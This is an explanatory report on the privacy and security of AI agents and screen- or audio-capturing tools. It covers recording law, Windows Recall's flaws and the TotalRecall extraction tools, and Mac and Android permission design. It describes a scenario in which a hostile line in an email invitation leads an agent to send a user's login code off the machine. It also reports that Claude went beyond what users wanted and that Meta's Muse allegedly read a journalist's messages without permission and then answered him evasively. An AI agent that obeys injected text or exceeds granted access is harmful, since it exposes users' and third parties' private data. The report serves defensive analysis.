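Meeting tools collect more than dictation tools because they record everyone present. Wispr's Notetaker uploads audio, which Wispr keeps for seven days, and the transcripts and summaries stay in Wispr's cloud after that. Outside auditors examined Flow's dictation service but not Notetaker, which launched after the audit period.

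### People who haven't agreed

The user of a recording tool can read its settings and turn recording off, but other people in a meeting or at the next desk often don't know that it is running.

US federal law generally allows a conversation to be recorded if one participant has agreed, and that participant can be the person using the listening tool. California and about ten other states require everyone's agreement, at least for confidential conversations. In California, people who are recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is more. In Germany, recording someone's private speech without authorisation is a crime. Someone who leaves a listening tool running during a call may therefore break a law that applies only where the other person is.

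Courts have also had to decide how the law treats the company that processes the sound. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies' customer service lines sued Google over software that transcribed and analysed their calls. In 2025 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead. She held that Google could count as an outside eavesdropper if it was able to use the calls for its own purposes, such as training AI models, whether or not it had done so. By that reasoning, a company that can use the audio only to serve its customer is in a safer position than one that reserves the right to train on it. The ruling came early in the case and didn't decide whether Google had broken the law. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in 2025, a man who had no Otter account alleged that the company's meeting assistant had recorded him on a video call.

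Accidental triggers have led to lawsuits too. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle *Lopez v. Apple*, in which users complained that Siri had recorded private conversations after activating by mistake. Apple denied doing anything wrong.

Recording laws fit screen capture less well, because a person who receives a chat message is entitled to read it, and taking a picture of it usually isn't eavesdropping. European data protection law may still apply, but it exempts purely personal or household activities. The EU's Court of Justice read that exemption narrowly in the 2014 *Ryneš* case, about a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. It isn't clear how that reasoning would apply to a private screen history containing friends' messages. An employer that records customers' data this way can't rely on the exemption.

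### Speech mistaken for a command

An agent that acts on its user's speech can also act on speech from someone else. In 2017, a question in a Burger King television advert prompted Google Home speakers in viewers' houses to read out the Wikipedia article about the Whopper. Pranksters edited the article, so some speakers read out false ingredients. Within hours, Google stopped the speakers from responding to the advert.

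A listening device can share a private conversation without anyone intending it. In 2018 an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. According to Amazon, the device misheard parts of the conversation as "Alexa", a request to send a message, the contact's name, and, when it asked aloud for confirmation, "right". The couple apparently didn't notice the question. Spoken confirmation is a weak check if the device that misheard the command can also mishear the answer.

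Cross-application agents can do more than a smart speaker could in 2018. If the user tells an agent to accept an invitation while a colleague nearby says "no, decline it", the microphone picks up both. A video in another window may also contain sentences that sound like requests. Holding down a key to talk prevents most of this, because the agent ignores everything said while the key is up. Software can also subtract the sound the computer is playing, which helps with the video but not with a television across the room. Some assistants try to recognise their owner's voice, but a good recording can imitate it. Gemini's reasoning setting, which is meant to separate instructions from dictation, doesn't identify who is speaking.

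### Recall in 2024

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds, extracted its text on the device, and let the user search the results. Microsoft promised that the images would stay on the computer and that it wouldn't train AI on them.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work for Microsoft, got the software running before its release. In *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, he agreed that the processing was local, but found the extracted text in a plain-text database in the user's own folder. Several days of text took up about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of activity in seconds. He also showed that another user account on the same computer could access the database. Deleted and disappearing messages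 stayed in it. The programmer Willison (2024) pointed out that malware could now target a single file.

Beaumont then attacked his own data with an ordinary infostealer, a type of malware that searches a computer for passwords and sends them to criminals. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data. Alexander Hagenah, a security specialist, published a tool called TotalRecall that copied the screenshots and the database and searched them for passwords, card numbers and similar data. He told Help Net Security that he wanted the public to know about the danger (*TotalRecall shows how easily data collected by Windows Recall can be stolen*).

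Copilot+ PCs encrypted their disks. Encrypting stored data, known as encryption at rest, mainly protects the data if someone steals the computer while it is locked or switched off. Once the user signs in, Windows decrypts files for the programs running under the user's account, including any malware.

Microsoft responded in June with its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, the search index would have its own encryption, and users would have to confirm their identity before searching. Less than a week before the planned launch on 18 June, Microsoft postponed the general release and limited Recall to members of its testing programme.

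### The redesign

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture*, published in September 2024, describes a new architecture for Recall. Recall encrypts each screenshot with a separate key and protects the keys inside an enclave, an area of memory that even an administrator's programs can't read. The computer's security chip ties the keys to the user's identity. To search, the user signs in with Windows Hello, which recognises a face or fingerprint. The enclave runs the search and releases only what the user asked for, and the authorisation expires after a while. Microsoft wrote that this restricts malware that tries to "ride along" when the user signs in.

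The program that displays the results on screen runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft calls it untrusted in its description of the design.

A filter for passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers is on by default. Users can exclude apps and websites, and Recall leaves out private browsing in supported browsers. The redesign gives no control to the people whose messages appear on the screen, though Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s Recall brawl* describes how the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall from capturing its window. Microsoft released the redesigned Recall to Copilot+ PC owners in April 2025, still labelled a preview, as it announced in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025).

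### What testers found

The filter did badly in an early test. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* (December 2024) reported that it worked on only two shopping sites. It had improved by August 2025, when The Register's *Tested* (2025) found that it blocked many bank details, some passwords and most Social Security numbers on a Copilot+ laptop.

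The filter seems to depend heavily on the words around a number. Recall left out a card form the reporter had made, but captured it once he removed phrases such as "Enter payment info". It left out a list labelled with the words "username" and "password", but captured the same kind of list without those words. The filter also seems likely to miss a login code in a chat message, which is often just six digits in an ordinary sentence, though The Register didn't test this. Recall recognised a photo of a passport, but not when another window partly covered it.

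The reporter also opened his whole Recall history from a second computer, using remote-access software and a PIN instead of facial recognition. Microsoft's 2024 description lists a PIN as a fallback so that a broken sensor doesn't lock users out of their data, although the reporter wrote that the company hadn't mentioned it. The fallback also lets a partner or housemate who knows the PIN read the whole history. Peter Snyder of the browser company Brave gave The Register the example of an abusive partner discovering that the user had visited websites that offer help. Microsoft declined to comment on the tests.

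In 2026 Hagenah tested whether malware could still ride along with a user's sign-in. He targeted the program that displays Recall's data, which had no protection against interference from other programs in the same account. He found no flaw in the encryption and called the enclave "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. His new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, needs no administrator rights. It waits for the user to sign in to Recall, or makes the real Windows sign-in prompt appear, and can then collect everything Recall has captured. According to the Ars Technica excerpt in Slashdot's *'TotalRecall Reloaded' Tool Finds a Side Entrance To Windows 11 Recall Database*, interception can continue after the user closes Recall, and the tool can do a few things without a sign-in, including copying the latest screenshot and deleting the whole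 history.

Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, telling him that the behaviour "does not represent a bypass of a security boundary", according to CSO Online's *Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026). Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) gives Microsoft's reasoning that Windows deliberately lets programs interact with one another, as antivirus software has to.

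Microsoft's position is defensible under Windows' own rules on integrity levels. But in 2024 it told users that the new design would restrict this kind of theft, and Hagenah showed that malware could wait for a single sign-in and then take the whole record. He told CSO Online that protecting the display program would stop his technique, but he thought a lasting fix would have to keep readable data inside protected software until it reaches the screen.

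Beaumont reported separately in March that an ordinary program could still read the database, and that no security software had raised an alarm. He did not specify in his short post whether the user had to sign in to Recall first. The number of people at risk is limited for now because Recall is optional and, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft’s Windows Recall still raises security* (2026), fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it in April.

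### Local storage compared with cloud processing

Keeping all data on the device is most effective against harm from the company that would otherwise receive it. Recall's critics found serious flaws in its storage but did not show that Microsoft had collected anyone's screenshots. Keeping data on the device also helps the people the user talks to, because one fewer organisation has their words. The processing has to be local too, which it isn't when Computer History writes its summaries. An agreement not to retain data shortens the time a company holds it, but the user has to trust the company to comply.

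Local storage does not protect a history from other programs on the device, and it leaves a copy they could steal. A cloud service could reduce that risk by leaving no copy on the computer, but Flow, Typeless and Raycast all process audio in the cloud and also keep a local history. Their users therefore have to trust both the company's servers and every program they install. Someone who steals the account password may also be able to read a cloud record from anywhere.

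Neither arrangement protects against the person who wrote the hostile line in the invitation, since a local model can follow it too. If that model can also send replies, it can send the login code off the machine without any cloud model.

Whether the agent makes fewer mistakes with local or cloud processing depends on the quality of the model. Companies can run larger models on servers than most laptops can, so cloud processing may produce fewer errors. But cloud processing stops working when the connection fails, and a slow connection gives the user more time to switch windows before the text arrives.

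Capturing less helps wherever the data ends up. According to Huculak's *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (2026), Microsoft is testing a memory app, Project Pantheon, in which users choose what to save instead of having their screen recorded automatically. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes it as a cloud program with a chat window for searching and no launch date yet. Users would have to trust Microsoft with whatever they saved, but that might be ten items a day instead of 5,760 images, and it would include a login code only if they had saved one. Microsoft doesn't seem to be giving up on automatic capture, however. In November 2026 the German site FinanzNachrichten carried a report, *Windows 11* (2026), that the company plans to offer Recall more widely after making some changes.

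## What a permission covers and how operating systems divide it

To answer the invitation safely, the agent should read little beyond the mail window. The operating system's permissions determine whether a user can enforce that limit, and many of them cover far more than one window.

### Five dimensions

A permission belongs to one program. How much it gives that program depends on:

1. the data it covers, from a single email to every file on the disk
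2. the other applications the program may read or operate
3. the actions it allows, such as reading, changing, deleting or sending
4. how long it lasts
5. the purpose it is for

A program can do as it likes in any respect that its permission doesn't limit. For example, the microphone permission on a Mac limits the data to sound, but a dictation app with that permission can record for ten seconds or all day and use the recording for any purpose.

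Purpose is the hardest part of a permission to enforce. When a program opens an email, the operating system can check which file it is, which program is requesting it, whether the request is to read or write, and whether the permission is still valid, but it can't check whether the program will use the email to draft a reply or to build an advertising profile. At most, it can show the user the reason the developer gives.

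Older systems mainly limit which data can be accessed. Unix, whose design underlies macOS and Linux, records which users may read, change or run each file. Unlike many newer permissions, these separate reading from changing, but they apply to users, not programs. *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025), an article on the Mac website The Eclectic Light Company, points out that an app runs with its user's full privileges. A photo editor can therefore open the same emails as the mail program for as long as it stays installed.

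Apple later added a second check, called Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* says macOS has enforced user consent for files since version 10.15, which came out in 2019. The user's consent can't override the Unix rules, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *TCC*, so an app has to pass both checks.

In a 2018 talk to developers, Apple described two ways in which macOS captures a user's decision. With intent, the user picks a file in an "open" dialog or drags it onto an app, and the app gets that file. With consent, a dialog asks whether the app may have access. Intent keeps permissions narrow almost automatically, because the user chooses the data when the app needs it. It suits agents poorly, because people want an agent to find the right email by itself. Tsai's *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access* notes that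 the Mac's privacy settings leave out access given this way, which also makes it hard to review later.

### The separate settings on the Mac

Before macOS 27, the 2026 version, a Mac agent relied mainly on four settings. Accessibility and Screen Recording were the two that Codex asks for. Automation let the agent send scripting commands to another app, such as one to create an event in Calendar. Full Disk Access let it read nearly all stored data, including messages, mail and browsing history, without opening the apps the data belonged to.

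Automation and Full Disk Access date from macOS Mojave in 2018. A developer explained at the time, in *Users are in for a bad experience with the Mojave app restrictions*, that Mojave stopped apps from scripting one another or handling one another's files unless the user agreed. Each Automation grant names a second application, so a user can let an agent script Calendar but not Mail. Accessibility, Screen Recording and Full Disk Access offered no such choice, although an app could avoid needing Screen Recording by using a system picker in which the user selects one window to share.

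Some programs have to hold a permission that gives them far more power than they need. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a workplace monitoring tool writes that the tool uses Accessibility only to read the title of the active window. The same permission would also let the tool operate the Mac.

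The settings also overlap. A user who refuses an agent Full Disk Access can still expose the same messages by granting Accessibility, because the agent can then open the chat program and scroll through them. Conversely, an agent with Full Disk Access might find the login code in the chat program's stored files even if the chat window is closed.

Full Disk Access could once lead to further permissions, because it included access to the database of the user's privacy choices. Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes a post reporting that macOS 27 moved that database, so an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer change the user's privacy settings. According to the post, macOS 27 also now protects the data folders of certain apps, which its writer noticed when Terminal, the Mac's command window, could no longer open Firefox's profile folder.

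The program that holds a permission may not be the one the user has in mind. When a coding agent runs inside Terminal, macOS generally applies Terminal's permissions to it. If the user gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago to fix a problem, the agent gets that access too, without a new prompt.

The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) advises reserving Full Disk Access for apps that need files everywhere, such as backup programs. Even then, users have to trust the supplier to behave well and to protect its software from attackers. The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because many apps that need only one protected folder have had no other way to reach it.

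### One switch, and a warning

Apple changed the Accessibility setting late in the testing of macOS 27. On 13 August 2026, dmccluskey (2026), an administrator of company Macs, complained in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control* about new prompts that seemed impossible to manage centrally. By the sixth beta, Apple had renamed Accessibility "Device Control and Data Access", according to the developer forum thread.

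This combined setting was still in place in macOS 27.2. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) repeats Apple's list of what it let an app do, which included viewing and sending email, editing contacts and photos, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app. The new name was clearer than "Accessibility", which few people would connect with their email. But the user still had a single switch for all of it, and the setting set no limit on any of the five dimensions.

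Full Disk Access remained a separate setting, and on 2 October 2026 Apple warned developers about it. The warning followed a dispute over whether Meta's Muse agent had read a journalist's private messages without permission. *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the warning, in which Apple explained that Full Disk Access largely sidesteps the Mac's other privacy controls so that backup apps can work. Apple wrote that some developers were using it in ways that could put users at risk, and that the risk would "grow substantially" as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. It promised new controls that would require "very explicit user action" to grant this access.

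Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026) contrasts the Mac with the iPhone, where by default no app can reach another app's data. Some Mac users feared that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access, which would have moved the Mac closer to the iPhone model.

### What changed in macOS 27.3

In the second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November 2026, Apple kept Full Disk Access but made it harder to grant in full.

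Apple split the combined setting in two. The new Accessibility setting is for assistive technology such as screen readers. Other apps that need to control the Mac, including most agents, go under System & App Protection Override. There the user can choose which apps the agent may control, such as Mail but not Messages, and can also have macOS prompt them every time the agent needs access.

An unrestricted override is still available. *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) quotes Apple's explanation that an app with this override can see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke. An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app uses the override to control another.

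Full Disk Access got a similar choice between chosen folders and everything. In *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, Tsai (2026) reports that when a user adds an app, the default button is "Choose Folders". To give the app access to everything, the user has to pick "Bypass System Protections" instead, click a separate red button for each type of data, turn on the access, and enter a password.

Developers of backup software and assistive technology can ask Apple to exempt their apps from most of this with an entitlement, a signed label in an app that macOS checks before allowing certain actions. With the entitlement, new installations work as they did before macOS 27.3. Apps that Apple already knows keep their old behaviour for now without one, according to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

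Permissions that users granted earlier also stay in force. This keeps existing software working, but it leaves the agents that prompted the change largely unaffected on Macs where they already have full access. A user who wants the narrower permission has to know it exists and set up access again.

On 3 December, testers of the third beta found that Apple had added a feature called Private Folders. Neto (2026), in *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app*, reports that when an app asks for access to the folder that holds the user's mail or messages, macOS now shows how many items the folder contains and how old the oldest is. The prompt also tells the user that the app will be able to read, change, delete and export these items, including future messages. Network drives and removable disks have separate prompts. AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much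 you risk* (2026) presents the feature as part of Apple's effort to limit what AI automation tools can reach.

Many apps keep their data in a database made up of a main file and two companion files. macOS has an interface that lets an app with access to the main file open the companions too, without access to the whole folder. Tsai (2026), in *Related Files Access Regression in macOS 27.3*, reports that since the second beta this has failed in protected folders, even if the user has granted Full Disk Access. The bug was still present in the release candidate, usually the last test version before the public one, which Apple had reached by 8 December. An app that asks for the whole folder works normally, so until Apple fixes the bug, as it presumably will, developers have a reason to ask for more access than they need.

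### Objections and defences

Michael Tsai, who develops Mac software, listed his complaints about Full Disk Access in October, before Apple showed the new design. His spam filter needs access to the user's mail but not to messages or browsing history, and he had no way to request the mail alone. Choosing folders resolves that complaint, though others remain.

The second beta had no programming interface for an app to tell macOS which folders it needed or find out which ones the user had allowed. The app had to explain in its own instructions which settings to open and which folders to pick. Backup developers had asked for something better long before. Tsai (2018), in *Mojave’s New Security and Privacy Protections Face Usability Challenges*, quotes Mike Bombich, the developer of a backup program, who had suggested a plain "Allow/Deny" dialog to Apple's privacy team that June. The Eclectic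 Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) quotes guidance that, except in very limited circumstances, an app has no good way to tell whether it has Full Disk Access.

An agent that searches the user's mail and finds no invitation may not be able to tell whether the invitation doesn't exist or macOS is hiding the folder, so it could tell the user something false. In the developer forum thread, one company reported seeing a version of this problem during the summer tests. After a user turned its program's permission off and on again, the program passed the check for access but got nothing back. A later test version seems to have fixed that fault.

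Private Folders may address part of the objection. In *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, Pandey (2026) describes the feature as letting apps request specific sensitive folders. If so, developers no longer have to send users to the settings to find the right folder. It isn't clear whether an app can also check which folders it already has access to.

Tsai also wants a read-only option. He argues that users would share data more readily if they knew an app couldn't damage it, and that developers wouldn't have to frighten users by asking for more access than their apps need. This is a fair point about actions, the third dimension, which the new folder choice doesn't address. For example, an agent that only has to find the invitation doesn't need permission to delete it.

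Read-only access would protect less against theft. Tsai blocks most of his apps from the network, so he worries less about what they read. An agent that sends captured content to a cloud model needs network access, and an attacker only needs to read the login code to steal it.

Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, has the opposite complaint. He says developers asked for fewer prompts so that agents could work without supervision, and Apple responded with more alarming ones. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, quotes his example of an empty Mac with "no data to protect", which he still can't leave unattended to build iPhone apps.

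The example is a good one because a prompt protects a person's data by making that person decide, and on a machine with no personal data it protects very little. An agent that works overnight also can't wait for someone to click. But macOS can't easily distinguish an empty test machine from one that holds personal data, and an attacker would describe any Mac as a test machine. The full override also remains available, so the extra work may be mostly in setting up the machine, and there would be more of it for people who often create and erase test machines.

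Company IT departments used to be able to skip such prompts by installing a profile that gave a program Accessibility access on every company Mac. According to Apple documentation quoted in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, another forum thread, macOS 27.0 removes that ability. Apple's replacement is a single prompt that shows the app, the organisation and the organisation's written justification, and the employee can decline it. The maker of the workplace monitoring tool objected that its program runs in the background, with no window in which to ask. Another developer found that the old profiles still worked, but that users could switch the access off. An Apple engineer replied that this was expected, because "we really want the user to be in control here".

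The employer's justification is a rare attempt to state a purpose. Apps have to give a reason when they ask for the user's contacts, but Full Disk Access has no place for one, which Tsai also complained about. Jason Anthony Guy, a writer whom Tsai quotes, thinks Apple will probably add one. A stated reason would help users judge a request, but it wouldn't stop an app from using the data for something else.

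Others welcomed the changes. John Gruber, who had worried that Apple might tighten the controls too much, wrote that they add clarity and give users more control over their Macs. Federico Viticci, who had feared the end of Full Disk Access, argues that experts can still click through the warnings, while everyone else can now confine an agent to particular folders. He says this might persuade more people to try agents from companies they don't fully trust. That depends on the agents working properly with partial access, and Kevin Grant, a developer, doubts that many apps will handle every combination of permissions a user might grant or deny.

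Viticci is also somewhat sympathetic to the suspicion that the warnings benefit Apple commercially. Apple's own Siri can reach comparable data without the same steps, and it isn't listed among the apps with Full Disk Access. Apple can answer that users already trust it with the whole operating system. But Siri, like other agents, reads text written by strangers, so the risk that justifies the warnings applies to it too.

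The indicator has had a mixed reception. Testers who use window managers, which rearrange windows, complained that it stays in the menu bar almost permanently, and some have found a way to hide it. It shows when one app is controlling another, but it doesn't provide the record Tsai asked for in October of what an app did with its access.

### Android's accessibility service

Android divides some permissions finely. Since Android 11 in 2020, users have been able to grant an app access to the camera, microphone or location "only this time". Permission to control other apps is much cruder. The user can only turn an app's accessibility service on or off, and while it is on, it covers whatever is on the screen. The developer can limit the service to certain apps, but the user can't.

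Criminals have abused Android's accessibility permission for about a decade. Their malware usually poses as something useful, such as a parcel tracker or an update, and persuades the user to turn on its accessibility service. With that one permission, it can read passwords as the user types them, press buttons to approve further permissions, and make payments in a banking app. In 2020 the security company ThreatFabric reported that a version of the Cerberus malware could read login codes from Google's Authenticator app. In 2025 the company described Sturnus, malware that read WhatsApp, Telegram and Signal conversations from the screen. The apps' encryption did not prevent this because the phone had already decrypted the messages to display them.

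Google first tried to solve the problem by restricting who could use the interface. In November 2017 it told developers that apps in its Play Store could use accessibility services only to help people with disabilities. Password managers and automation tools depended on them too, and after an outcry Google paused the plan within weeks. Since then it has added narrower limits:

- Google Play requires developers to declare what they use the interface for, and distinguishes real accessibility tools from other apps.
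- Android 13 (2022) blocks the setting for many apps installed from outside an app store, unless the user first lifts the restriction. Criminals found installers that got round this, and Google tightened the rule in Android 15.
- Android 14 (2023) lets an app hide sensitive parts of its window from services that don't declare themselves accessibility tools.
- Android 16 (2025) can prevent users from turning on a service during a phone call, because scammers talk their victims through the steps.
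- From January 2026, Google Play's rules bar apps from using the interface to plan and carry out actions autonomously.
- Test versions of Android 17 in 2026 go further for people who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode. It withholds the interface from apps that aren't accessibility tools.

The January rule matters most for agents because they plan and carry out actions autonomously. It is a store rule, so Android itself would still let an agent from another source ask for the permission.

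Agents that come with the phone, such as ByteDance's Doubao assistant and Google's own agent, don't need it, because they can use permissions that Android reserves for the device maker's software. The restriction improves security because malware can't obtain these permissions by deceiving the user. But it also lets the phone's maker decide which agents can exist, and Google competes with the companies it keeps out. The complaint resembles the one about Siri, but it is stronger here because a determined Mac user can still give a rival agent nearly full access.

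### The conflict with assistive technology

A screen reader, a voice-control program or a switch (a button that lets someone with limited movement operate a computer) needs almost everything a cross-application agent needs, including access to apps that didn't exist when the user installed it.

Limits that make sense for an agent could make assistive tools useless. A screen reader with access only to Mail could not read any other program aloud, perhaps including the settings the user would need to change that access. A series of warnings with red buttons is also much harder to get through for someone who hears the screen one element at a time.

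Apple's entitlement is meant to separate assistive apps from agents by identity. macOS 27.3 offers a simple choice to allow or not allow for approved assistive apps, and applies the stricter setting to agents. Google's accessibility tools category and the Windows exception for signed assistive programs work similarly.

For a conventional screen reader, this works. The user gets a simple prompt, and an agent can't qualify for the exception just by being described as helpful. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose product like Wispr Flow, which is assistive technology for someone with a repetitive strain injury who dictates everything. A person who can't use a mouse may get more help from an agent that understands "accept this invitation" than from a traditional voice-control program that makes them name each button. If the agent has no entitlement, this person has to get through all the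 warnings, although they need the access more than other users do.

An entitlement is attached to an app, but whether that app is an aid depends on the disability of the person using it. Letting users declare that they need an app as an aid would be fairer to them, but malware could prompt its victims to make the same declaration. A company that reviews apps one by one avoids this problem but has to decide what counts as an aid. Small developers and people who write their own scripts are likely to find that process hardest. Apple hasn't yet published the full terms, and Tsai couldn't tell whether the equivalent entitlement for backup apps only skips the warnings or also unlocks functions that other apps lose.

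An entitlement doesn't make the access safer either. If the maker of an approved screen reader adds an AI model that can act on what it reads, a hostile line in an email could mislead the model as it could any other agent, and the model would have access to every app on the Mac. The entitlement spares many disabled users a real burden, but it doesn't resolve the underlying conflict. Apple could reduce the risk by attaching conditions, such as requiring an approved app's AI features to use the stricter setting.

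### The narrowest grant for the invitation

The table compares what the invitation task needs with what the user would have to grant an agent that works through other apps' windows. The macOS 27.3 column assumes the user picks the narrowest options.

| Dimension | The task | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 | Android accessibility service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One email and one day of the calendar | Anything in any app | Anything in Mail and Calendar | Anything on the screen that apps don't hide |
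| Applications | Mail and calendar | All | Mail and Calendar | All |
| Actions | Read one email, send one reply, add one event | Read and control | Read and control | Read and control |
| Duration | A minute or two | Until the user turns it off | macOS asks each time | Until the user turns it off |
| Purpose | Answering this invitation | None stated | None stated | The developer's description, which Android can't enforce |

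macOS 27.3 makes a real difference to the login code. With access to Mail and Calendar only, the agent can't read the chat window, whatever the hostile line tells it to do. The user would have to be careful not to give the agent Screen Recording for the whole display as well, since that would bring the chat back into view. And the code is safe only because it happens to be in a different app. If the service had sent it by email, the agent could read it and forward it without leaving Mail. The same goes for every other message in the mailbox.

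A user can grant much less access by doing a little more by hand. On a Mac, the user can select the email's text and pass it to the agent, which prepares a reply for the user to send. Since 2023, macOS has offered an "add only" calendar permission, which lets an app create events without seeing existing ones. The agent then couldn't warn the user of a clash, but it would have no access to the chat, the rest of the mailbox or the rest of the calendar.

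Android allows something similar without a standing permission. The user shares the selected text with the agent, which opens a draft email and a filled-in calendar entry for the user to send and save. The hostile line might still get into the draft, but the agent never had the code, and the user sees the reply before sending it.

Windows has no permission that limits ordinary desktop programs to particular apps, so the narrowest arrangement is to run the agent in a separate account with its own access rights. On a Linux desktop that uses Wayland, the user can share only the mail window, so the agent cannot see an open chat. The permission to type and click covers more than that window, so the agent can still type into the chat.

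## Whether the user has understood and agreed

A user who knows that an agent can read every window is entitled to allow it. But the operating system records only that someone clicked a button or moved a switch, which they may have done without understanding or wanting that access.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of consent in medicine. In the first, a patient knowingly and freely authorises a treatment. In the second, the patient satisfies the hospital's rules, usually with a signature. A patient who signs without understanding has consented only in the second sense, but the hospital's file doesn't show whether the patient understood.

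A user can grant a permission, just as they can sign a form, without fully understanding what they are agreeing to. Apple more or less conceded this in its October warning about Full Disk Access, which Gruber (2026) reproduces in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*. Apple wrote that some developers were exposing people's mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Those developers' apps all had the permission, since they couldn't have read the data without it.

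### The argument for prompts

The case that a permission prompt protects the user depends on four premises:

1. The user reads the prompt.
2. The user understands what access it describes.
3. The user can foresee what the program will do with the access.
4. The user can refuse and still use the product.

If all four hold, a program gets only the access its user has knowingly chosen to give. If one fails, the system still records a permission, but the record is weak evidence of what the user wanted.

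Even if most people click through permission prompts, the prompts stop software from taking access silently and give careful users a chance to object. But this doesn't show that any particular user agreed to what an agent did.

### Reading and understanding

The best-known evidence is from Android in 2012, when users saw an app's permissions at installation and had to accept them all or do without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the online survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. However, a minority noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well.

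Android apps now ask for sensitive access while they are running, so these figures are a baseline rather than a measure of today's prompts. People also heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Design and experience probably both matter, since people learn to dismiss a warning that is usually a false alarm. The results give some support to Apple's decision to make full access to a Mac look alarming.

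Adding a reason to a permission prompt may not help users judge the request. Tan, Nguyen, Theodorides and colleagues (2014) surveyed 772 smartphone users and found that people approved requests more often when the developer had included an explanation. This helps honest developers with a sensible reason, but dishonest developers can also write explanations.

### When the agent keeps asking

A phone app typically asks for microphone access once, but an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day, and most of the requests will be harmless. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining such requests and just approve them.

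Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. Prompts therefore rarely change what happens, though this doesn't prove that users are fatigued, because perhaps 93% of the requests deserved approval. If an agent asks for permission 40 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful, the user will meet a harmful request about once in 50 days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones, and few people would still be reading closely by then.

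Anthropic has introduced a mode in which a second model checks actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's own test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the checker missed 17%. It is hard to say whether a person clicking through the same requests would have caught more.

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run this way in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with hundreds of sessions. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them may be supervising better, by watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. But these are mostly programmers, who can often undo a bad change, whereas an agent that sends someone a login code can't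 take it back.

Fewer, larger approvals have their own weakness. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with AI agents on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agents planned each task before carrying it out, and participants could be involved at both stages. The study found that people easily put too much trust in plausible-looking plans. A plan to "read the invitation, check for conflicts and reply" also looks plausible, but it doesn't mention that checking for conflicts might include reading the chat.

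### The dispute over Muse

A user cannot foresee what an agent will do without at least knowing what access it has. In September 2026, a journalist and Meta publicly disagreed about what access an agent had.

Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., was messaging his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, about the new iPhones. Moments later, Meta's Muse agent sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. Muse also mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten wrote that he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered choosing not to.

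Aten asked Muse how it knew. According to a report in The Verge that Tsai quotes, Muse answered, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history". Aten then asked how it was receiving the previews, and Muse had no good answer.

Meta denied that Muse could have read Aten's messages without his consent. *Журналіст припустив, що Muse читає особисті повідомлення користувача без дозволу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, includes replies from two Meta executives. David Singleton, of Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Aten that a user has to complete three separate steps in the app, and that macOS adds its own protection that even a bug in Muse couldn't bypass. Andy Stone, a vice president for communications, wrote that both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector have to be on.

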